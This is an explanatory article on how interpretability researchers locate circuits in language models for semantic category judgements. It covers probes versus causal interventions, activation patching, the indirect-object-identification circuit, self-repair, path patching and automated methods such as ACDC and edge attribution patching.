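# Locating circuits in language models for semantic category distinctions

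## What is a circuit, and what is a semantic category judgement?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Their predictions tend to fit facts such as which things are flowers, or that people can inspect bridges but storms can't, even though nobody programs these facts in. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, want to know which internal parts produce this behaviour. They usually answer by identifying a circuit, which is a small set of parts, with the connections between them, that reproduces the behaviour more or less on its own.

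### From tokens to logits

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on it keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer holds several attention heads and one MLP (a small feed-forward network). Every head and every MLP computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the outcome as a sum, which in terms of single heads becomes

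$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_j a_{\ell j} + m_\ell\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which complicates the bookkeeping but not the idea.) Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can ask what each term put into it, or swap one term for another and let the rest of the computation run on.

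Attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies into the current position. In "Roses are a type of", a head working at "of" can fetch information from "Roses". An MLP applies the same nonlinear function at each position separately, so it can't move information between them. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving stored facts.

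At the last position, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and scales the results to add up to one, so the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A difference of 0 means the two tokens are equally likely, and a difference of 3 means one is about twenty times as likely as the other. Many experiments in this field measure effects as logit differences.

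### The model as a graph

A component here means an attention head or an MLP. Each component's input is the residual stream, which is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so every earlier component has a connection to it, called an edge. The model is then a graph that runs from the input tokens through the components to the logits.

The graph is dense even for a small model. GPT-2 small, the model circuit researchers have studied most, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, with 12 heads and one MLP in each of its 12 layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in its graph. The number is so large because each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value), and each input has its own edge from every component in the layers below.

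A circuit is a small part of this graph that does a particular task. Hanna and colleagues define it as the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour, meaning that the model still shows the behaviour when the experimenter corrupts every edge outside the subgraph. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), a later comparison of ten tasks, gives 5% of the model as the usual upper limit on a circuit's size.

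A task here consists of a set of prompts, a matched set that calls for different answers, and a number that measures which answer the model favours. A circuit is therefore specific to one model, one family of prompts and one measure, and a researcher who changes the sentence template may well find a different circuit. Researchers need further experiments to learn what each part of a circuit computes, because the circuit itself is only a list of heads and edges.

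### Category judgements in a model that predicts tokens

Researchers can test whether a language model treats a rose as a flower by writing a prompt in which the probable next token depends on the category. "Judgement" here means the resulting pattern of probabilities, and does not imply that the model understands the category. Researchers have built such prompts in at least four ways.

The most direct way to test a semantic category judgement is to have the model name the category. In their 2025 comparison, Hanna and colleagues used prompts such as "Roses are a type of", which the model should continue with "flower". The matched prompt replaces "roses" with "diamonds", and the score is the probability of "flower" minus that of "gem".

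A category can also affect which words are likely to come next without being named. After "The bridge was inspected by the", the likely continuations are people, such as "engineer". Changing "inspected" to "flooded" makes things like "storm" likely instead. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) uses pairs like this to study the animate–inanimate distinction. Because no single word is correct, the study compares the average logit of several hundred nouns for people with that of several hundred nouns for inanimate things.

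Selecting from a list is different again, because the answer is already in the prompt. Given "peach, bus, lamp. Find the fruit:", the model only has to repeat one of the three words, but it must use the category to choose which one. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of prompt.

Finally, a model may extend a property from a category to its members. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked models questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". "Daxable" is a made-up word, so the models cannot have memorised the answer. The models' preferred answer matched the taxonomy for 79% to 90% of the pairs. However, "Yes" also tended to be more probable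 the more similar the two categories were, so behaviour that looks like knowledge of a taxonomy may partly reflect similarity.

One mechanism may not serve all four, because naming a category requires the model to produce a word that isn't in the prompt, while picking from a list requires it to find one that is already there.

There is now little doubt that next-token training can produce category structure. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities with nonsense names, arranged them in a three-level tree, and mixed sentences about their properties into the ordinary training text of existing models. Entities on the same branch shared properties, but no sentence stated the tree itself. The text also gave one further property to a single entity only. The models associated that property with the entity's nearest neighbour in the tree more strongly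 than they associated the neighbour with properties taught only for entities in other categories. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. They also rebuilt the tree by clustering the models' internal vectors for the eight names, without error in one model and almost without error in another.

### Why finding a category in the activations is not enough

The model may use the clustered vectors to extend properties, but the clustering alone does not establish that it does. The same limitation applies to a much more common tool, the probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations. To probe for animacy, for example, a researcher could record the model's activations (its internal vectors) on many nouns, label each noun as animate or inanimate, and train a simple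 classifier on part of the set. If the classifier does well on the remaining nouns, the activations contain information about animacy.

A probe can classify nouns as animate or inanimate from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that distinction. Animate and inanimate nouns differ in frequency and in the verbs that accompany them, and the probe may pick up those differences instead. It may also learn the distinction from its training labels. Or the activations may encode animacy in a form that no later component uses.

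Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read and what the model uses. They trained a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image instead of words, to count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same patches but the replacement did change the answer, so a researcher relying on probes alone would have chosen the wrong layers.

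Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by splitting the model's activations into thousands of features. Of the 16 features with the most weight in the probe, only two were among the 16 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered to both the probe and the answer flipped 13%, removing a larger set of these shared features flipped 27%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The comparison favored the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer, and the probe-only features still had more effect than random ones. Even so, a feature's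 weight in the probe was a poor guide to its effect on the model.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places this difference on the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations (whether A goes together with B), the next covers interventions (whether changing A changes B), and the third covers counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case had A been different). Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. In the paper's example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, this shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions of the test. It still may not be the only refusal mechanism, because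 other routes through the model may have the same effect.

Probes sit on the first rung of the causal ladder and circuit research starts on the second, but circuit papers often make claims that belong on a higher rung than their experiments reach. In a pilot check of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had shown. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable results. "The animacy circuit" is the kind of phrase they mean, and is safer to read as "a circuit that suffices for these prompts".

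### Two early interventions

The method has its roots in medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin from the part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models, where a change in the prompt corresponds to the drug and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

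They studied gendered pronouns. After "The nurse said that", one of their models gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rose from about 0.14 to about 13. To measure how much of this change passes through a given neuron (a single number inside the model), they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect.

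The experiments on attention heads used longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six heads selected by the search were in layers 4 and 5. For single neurons, the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer, so the location found for gender depended on the kind of component and the kind of sentence examined.

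Vig and colleagues ranked the model's parts. Two years later, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how such parts connect, again in GPT-2 small. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The circuit they found works roughly by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left.

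At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where. Induction heads, which rely on previous token heads earlier in the network, supply the same signal in a different way. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where they make the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. Negative name mover heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

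The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues counted each head separately at each token position, and by that count the circuit makes up 1.1% of the total. The full model favoured the right name by 3.56 logits on average, odds of about 35 to one, and the circuit alone recovered 87% of that margin. The circuit also suggested a way to fool the model: if it works by detecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should confuse it. Adding a sentence about her raised the rate at which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%.

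The researchers did not expect the seventh class of heads, which they named backup name movers. When they disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over the copying. Interventions can therefore mislead too, since removing a part that matters to the normal computation can have little effect on the output.

IOI is a limited guide to category judgements because the model needs only to copy a name that is already in the prompt. Wang and colleagues could explain most of the behaviour with attention heads alone. They did not analyse the MLPs, although disabling all but the first layer's destroyed the model's ability to do the task. To complete "Roses are a type of" with "flower", a model must get the link between the two words from its weights, because "flower" is not in the prompt. The MLPs are an obvious place to look for that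 link.

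## How does activation patching show which components matter?

Researchers can use activation patching to check whether an MLP, or any other component, supplies that link. They run the model on two similar prompts, copy one internal activation from the first run into the second, and measure how far the output moves towards the answer that suits the first prompt. A large movement means that the activation carries information that differs between the prompts and that later parts of the model use it, whereas a probe can show only that the activation carries the information.

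### The three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. The numbers in the example below are invented. A positive score means the model favours nouns for people over nouns for inanimate things.

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The bridge was inspected by the" and scores +1.2. The researcher saves the output of every component.
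2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes "The bridge was flooded by the" and scores -0.8. ("Corrupted" is only the conventional label, as nothing is wrong with the sentence.)
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the "flooded" prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one MLP with the output saved from the clean run. Every later component then works from the altered residual stream, and the score comes out at +0.4.

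The usual summary is the share of the clean-versus-corrupted difference that the patch recovers:

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{0.4-(-0.8)}{1.2-(-0.8)}=\frac{1.2}{2.0}=60\%$$

A patch scores 0% if it has no effect and 100% if it fully restores the clean behaviour. A component that works against the clean answer gets a negative score. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest, averages the scores over many prompt pairs, and looks for components that stand out. The scores need not add up to 100%. For example, if an early MLP recovers 60% and a later one recovers 50%, the two may carry the same information at different stages.

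The result also depends on where in the sentence the researcher patches. The two runs are identical up to "The bridge was", so a patch there changes nothing. At the verb, replacing the whole residual stream before the first layer amounts to changing "flooded" back to "inspected", so it recovers 100%. Replacing the whole residual stream at the final "the" after the last layer also recovers 100%, because the model computes the logits from it. Patches between these extremes are more informative because they show at which layers information about the verb reaches the end of the sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with coarse patches of this kind before patching single heads and MLPs.

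Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence would instead locate where the model represents the language. In the bridge example, both prompts require a noun after "by the", so patching misses the components that make the model predict a noun, however important they are.

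Ablation is less selective because it removes everything a component contributes. Setting an activation to zero can also disturb later components that rely on its usual value. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they used average activations instead in their study of indirect object identification (IOI). They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would still have encoded the fact that one name occurs twice. Averages have a weakness too, since the mean of several normal activations can be a value that the model never produces.

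### Turning a category into a pair of prompts

Many existing test sets for language models are unsuitable for patching because the sentences in each pair differ only in the last word. Punzo and colleagues give the example of "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture" from BLiMP, a widely used collection of sentence pairs. The model has to predict the last word, so the prompt is "Amanda was respected by some" in both cases, and patching activations from one to the other changes nothing. The prompts must differ before the answer position, as they do with "inspected" and "flooded".

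The two prompts must also line up token by token. If a tokenizer kept "inspected" whole but split "flooded" in two, every later word in the second prompt would shift one position later, and the researcher would be patching activations from one word onto another. Punzo and colleagues wanted the same pairs to work in four models with different tokenizers, so they dropped about two fifths of the pairs that had passed their plausibility check.

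Even an aligned pair usually differs in more than the category. "Flooded" suggests an inanimate cause, but it also relates to water, so a component that carries only the topic would make "storm" more likely and appear to be part of the animacy mechanism. Using many different verbs averages out most such accidental differences, but not those shared by the whole set. Verbs that suit an inanimate cause, such as "flooded", "crushed" and "shattered", tend to describe damage, so a circuit found with them may partly be a circuit for damage.

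Which words are changed in the prompt can determine which components a search finds. In IOI sentences, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which changed the right answer from "Mary" to "John". Patching single heads then found only one of the three name mover heads, which copy the answer into the prediction. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every version of the method found all three. A component's absence from one set of results is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the prompt when exploring, to narrow down what each component responds to, and a wide variety of changes when confirming a finished circuit.

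Some early work added random noise to the embeddings of the key words, which avoided the search for matching prompts. Kevin Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 to argue that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle MLPs. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they replaced tokens instead, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Patching several layers together also sharpened the peak, which was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of patching the same layers singly.

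They suspected that noise produces internal states unlike any the model meets in ordinary text, and they found some evidence for this in IOI. On normal prompts, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After noise, the heads put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement but only about half of it after noise. So the noise had damaged more than the information the experiment was meant to remove. Noise did not always exaggerate, since token replacement gave the sharper result in some arithmetic tasks. They nevertheless recommended token replacement wherever suitable prompts exist.

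### Scoring hundreds of acceptable answers

A single logit difference is enough for IOI, but not for a prompt that many nouns could complete. A score that compared only "captain" with "storm" would depend on the rest of the sentence, because a sentence about a ship favours "captain" over other people. The animacy study's comparison of two large word sets avoids this. For a set $A$ of animate nouns and a set $I$ of inanimate nouns, the average logit difference on a prompt $x$ is

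$$\text{avgLD}(x)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\text{logit}(a\mid x)-\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\text{logit}(i\mid x)$$

where $|A|$ and $|I|$ are the numbers of words in the sets. This equals the logarithm of a ratio between typical probabilities (geometric means) in the two sets. A score of +1.2 means that a typical noun for a person is about 3.3 times as probable as a typical noun for a thing.

This score gives every word the same weight, however improbable the word is. In a set of 400 words, a patch that raised "engineer", "inspector" and "surveyor" by 4 logits each would change the average by only 0.03, although it might change what the model writes next. The score therefore suits questions about the category as a whole, such as whether a component raises the logits of words for people in general, but it is a poor guide to which word the model will produce.

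One common alternative is a top-$k$ average, which includes only the highest-scoring words in each set. It reduces the influence of nouns that would never fit the sentence, but if the researcher picks the top words afresh for each prompt, the score compares different words in different runs. Another is the probability difference, which is the total probability of the correct category words minus that of the incorrect ones. Hanna and colleagues used it for hypernyms in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It stays close to the model's output, but a few likely words can determine it almost entirely. Punzo and colleagues compared the options for animacy and chose the full average because it covered all the words in both sets, behaved consistently across models and avoided the very small differences they got with probabilities.

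Probabilities also respond unevenly to the same internal change. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The average logit difference is close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so equal contributions change it by about the same amount whatever its starting value.

Zhang and Nanda found that measuring a patch's effect by probability can miss a component. GPT-2 small has two negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the right name. In the corrupted runs, that name already had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two heads reduced it by 0.022, less than the roughly 0.027 their test required to count an effect as unusual. The logit difference has no such floor, and they detected both heads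 with it. When the corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

Logit differences can also mislead. Suppose a patch only destroys the model's preference between people and things, so the score on the "flooded" prompt rises from -0.8 to 0. By the formula above, the patch has recovered 40% of the difference, although it has restored no information about the verb. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the two sides of the comparison separately. A real recovery should make nouns for people more probable and nouns for things less probable.

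A constant preference for one set of words is less of a problem. If nouns for people gain 1 logit in every run because they are more frequent in ordinary text, the three scores in the example become +2.2, +0.2 and +1.4, and the patch still recovers 60%. But Punzo and colleagues kept only pairs with a positive clean score and a negative corrupted score, and this pair would fail that filter because its corrupted score is now positive. The researcher's choice of words can therefore change which pairs pass the filter, even when it doesn't change the recovered share.

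### Patching in the other direction

All the patches so far put a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising does the reverse, for example by putting the MLP's output from the "flooded" prompt into the run on "inspected". Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The results can differ, so the same MLP could recover 60% in denoising but destroy only 15% in noising.

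Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with small imaginary circuits in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which determines the output. The circuit is an AND gate if C needs both inputs and an OR gate if either input is enough. Patching one component at a time gives the following results.

| Circuit | Clean into corrupted restores the behaviour at | Corrupted into clean breaks the behaviour at |
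|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| OR: C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

In the AND circuit, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. In the OR circuit, corrupting A alone has no effect because B still produces the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third kind of gate, in which the contributions of A and B add up, and shows that either restoring or corrupting components identifies both A and B.

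A hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the AND case. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved value already reflects the clean words and restoring it makes the earlier components irrelevant. Successful denoising therefore identifies a point the information passes through, but reveals little about the steps that produced that information.

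AND and OR gates also affect which circuits look complete. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, the smallest fully faithful circuit needs every edge of an AND gate but only one edge from each OR gate. So a researcher looking for a small circuit that reproduces a category judgement will tend to leave out alternative routes to it, even if the model uses them all the time.

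### Backup heads and self-repair

In GPT-2 small, backup name mover heads take over copying when the researcher disables the main heads. They resemble one input to an OR gate, except that both inputs to a true OR gate are always active. Patching one head at a time misses a backup that is completely inactive in the clean run. Its clean activation contains nothing useful, so patching it into a corrupted run restores nothing, and corrupting the head in a clean run breaks nothing.

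Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much such backup heads can mask the effect of removing the main ones. Removing the three main name mover heads reduced the model's preference for the right name, initially 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Removing them along with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group separately. To find the backups without knowing in advance which heads they were, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranked heads by how much their effect grew. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method's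 success depends on which heads are removed and not just on the model being damaged. Its main limitation is that the researcher must already know the main components.

This kind of compensation, called self-repair, also occurs outside IOI. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for it in ordinary text by comparing a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with the effect of replacing that output. If a head adds 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

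Some of this repair requires no backup component. Layer normalisation divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions count for more. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and have less to cancel once the head is removed. The two negative name mover heads work similarly, by suppressing a name the model is already about to predict. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name mover circuit to these heads.

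In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. They claim that the components that seem to compensate for a removed signal were already opposing it in the intact model. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the answer. They then shifted those neurons in steps from their normal values to the values for the opposite answer, and measured the contribution of later units at each step. The contributions changed roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing until the signal is weak enough. Of 81 units, 68 changed reliably with the signal, of which 52 opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them.

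The result is strong evidence against a switch for those units, but the proportions may not hold elsewhere because Ahmad and colleagues selected units that write words for truth or falsehood. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the true-or-false task, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text. How much each source compensates probably depends on the task and the intervention. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a total repair of 0.97 logits in GPT-2 XL with ten heads removed. Of this, 0.51 came from changes in MLPs and in heads that were neither removed nor involved in suppressing copying.

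Heimersheim and Nanda note that self-repair seldom hides a large effect completely. They cite a study in which later layers compensated for about 70% of the loss, which would still leave about 30% visible.

### Causes that patching can miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these problems to an old difficulty in philosophy. Patching relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so neither rock counts as a cause on its own.

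Mueller gives the example of two components in a language model that both make country names more likely, one in response to words about geography and the other in response to words about politics. In a narrow set of prompts containing both kinds of word, either component might be enough on its own. Removing one would then change little, so testing components one at a time would miss both. This method would systematically miss components that carry redundant information, so adding more prompts of the same type would not correct the error. Category judgements could easily have this problem, since a noun, a verb and the topic of the sentence may all indicate the same category.

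Backup heads are a different case, which philosophers call preemption. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Researchers can find the primary head with ordinary ablation, but they can find its backup only after removing the primary head.

Mueller's other objection concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say the boulder saved the hiker's life. Similarly, component A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while changing A has little effect on the output. If researchers keep only components that change the final answer, they can miss the steps that explain how an important component gets its input.

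Mueller demonstrates this with Pythia-70M, a small model, on the task of continuing numbered lists. An earlier circuit for the task contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that activated it. Mueller searched again, using the feature's activation as the score instead of the logits. The new circuit showed a sequence of steps: first-layer features responded to particular numbers, second-layer features to lists of numbers, and third-layer features to increasing lists. For category judgements, a researcher could similarly search for the components that activate an important MLP, even if those components have little effect on the logits for "flower" or "gem".

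Mueller's proposed remedies include more varied prompts, searches over combinations of components, and interventions that activate inactive components as well as ones that disable active components. Testing every combination is impossible because the number of combinations doubles with each added component. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated the two-rocks case in a large language model. Components with similar functions usually add to each other's effects, so each can still be detected on its own. The objection is a reason to distrust negative results more than positive ones.

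### Patching a single path

An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of the component, so it does not show how the effect reaches the output. Suppose an early MLP at "inspected" and a later attention head both matter. The head may carry the MLP's information to the end of the sentence, or the MLP may act by another route while the head only strengthens or weakens the result. Ordinary patching can give the same scores in both cases.

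Path patching tests the direct connection between two components, such as an MLP and a later attention head. The researcher runs the corrupted "flooded" prompt but replaces the MLP's contribution to the head's input with its value from the clean run. All other components that read from the MLP still receive its corrupted output. If the score recovers, the direct connection from the MLP to the head matters. The researcher can also patch the head's query, key and value inputs separately to learn whether the information affects where the head attends or what it copies.

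Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits, which revealed the name mover heads. They then patched paths into the name movers' queries, which revealed the S-inhibition heads, and continued towards the input. They allowed direct paths to run through MLPs but not through other attention heads. In a study of category judgements, allowing paths through MLPs could hide much of what the MLPs contribute.

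Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths through a network. A model with two successive layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input, computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

where $x_0$ to $x_3$ are all copies of the same input. Each copy belongs to one of the four paths from input to output. To test a claim about which paths matter, the researcher gives those paths the original input and all the others an input from a different prompt. If the claim is right, the output should hardly change.

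This test can show that a plausible explanation is incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied it to induction, the mechanism by which a model that has read "Nathan" earlier completes a later "N" with "athan". In a small two-layer model, the paths in the standard account explained only 28% of the effect of the induction heads. Adding paths through which the first layer's heads process the current word, and a few similar ones, raised this to 49%. The standard account described the main idea reasonably well but left out about half or more of what the heads were doing.

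Testing every path is infeasible in a larger model because each layer that adds its output to its input doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 24 such layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, so it has nearly 17 million paths at a single position, even without counting attention heads separately. Most circuit searches therefore test single edges, the shortest pieces of a path.

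### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Much of the advice from 2023 and 2024 is now standard practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) presents the three runs, the two directions and path patching as background. Matched prompts have largely replaced random noise, and logit-based scores are common where a task has clear alternatives. The animacy study by Punzo and colleagues is a good example of current practice for category judgements.

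Researchers agree less on which direction to patch in. Punzo and colleagues put clean activations into corrupted runs to measure what a circuit recovers, and did the reverse to test whether the model needs it. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, used noising to find its circuits. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends combining both directions during the search so that it recovers both AND gates and OR gates completely. That is sensible given the examples above, although it would still miss an inactive backup.

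Patching alone is also no longer considered enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining it with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated activations. The control patches guard against the problem described earlier, in which damage to the model looks like recovery.

Researchers depart from exact patching mainly because it takes so much computation. In GPT-2 small, testing each head and MLP takes 156 patched runs for every prompt pair, and testing each edge takes 32,491. Many studies, including the one on animacy, therefore estimate the effects from gradients and use real patches only to check the resulting circuit. But in early tests for *Failure by Interference*, the estimates produced circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, so the researchers went back to exact patching and limited the computation by testing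 only attention heads and leaving every MLP in the circuit.

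## How are circuits found when there are too many connections to test?

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so exact patching on 1,000 prompt pairs takes more than 32 million runs. Larger models need much more computation, because each added component brings an edge from every earlier one and each run takes longer. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) could patch every edge of GPT-2 small and of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, but not of the benchmark's models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

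### ACDC, the first automated search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates the search earlier researchers had done by hand. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the value each edge carries with its value from the corrupted run. If this moves the model's output probabilities away from the original ones by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

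One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had previously found by hand.

ACDC can handle some redundancy because it tests each edge after removing others. If either of two routes is enough, deleting one makes the other necessary, so ACDC keeps one of them. But each decision depends on the previous ones, so the runs have to happen in sequence, with at least one for every edge. Conmy and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts and metric, and in one case on the order in which ACDC tested the edges.

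### Estimating every edge from one gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these thousands of runs with three passes through the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, developed it from a suggestion by Neel Nanda.

Take an edge from component $u$ to component $v$. It carries the vector $z_u$ in the clean run and $z'_u$ in the corrupted run. The input to $v$ is a sum of such vectors, so patching this one edge changes the input by exactly $z'_u - z_u$. If the change is small, its effect on the output is roughly the size of the change multiplied by the slope:

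$$L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{clean}}\;\approx\;(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L$$

Here $L$ is a loss, usually the task's score with its sign reversed, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which $L$ changes with each number in the input to $v$. The right-hand side, the EAP score, is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the clean run. If the vectors had only two entries, a difference of (0.5, -1) and a gradient of (2, 0.3) would give a score of 1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7, meaning that corrupting the edge would raise the loss by an estimated 0.7.

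One forward pass on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt give all the differences. A single backward pass, the same calculation developers use to train a model, gives the gradient at every component. Each of the 32,491 scores is then a multiplication that takes little computation.

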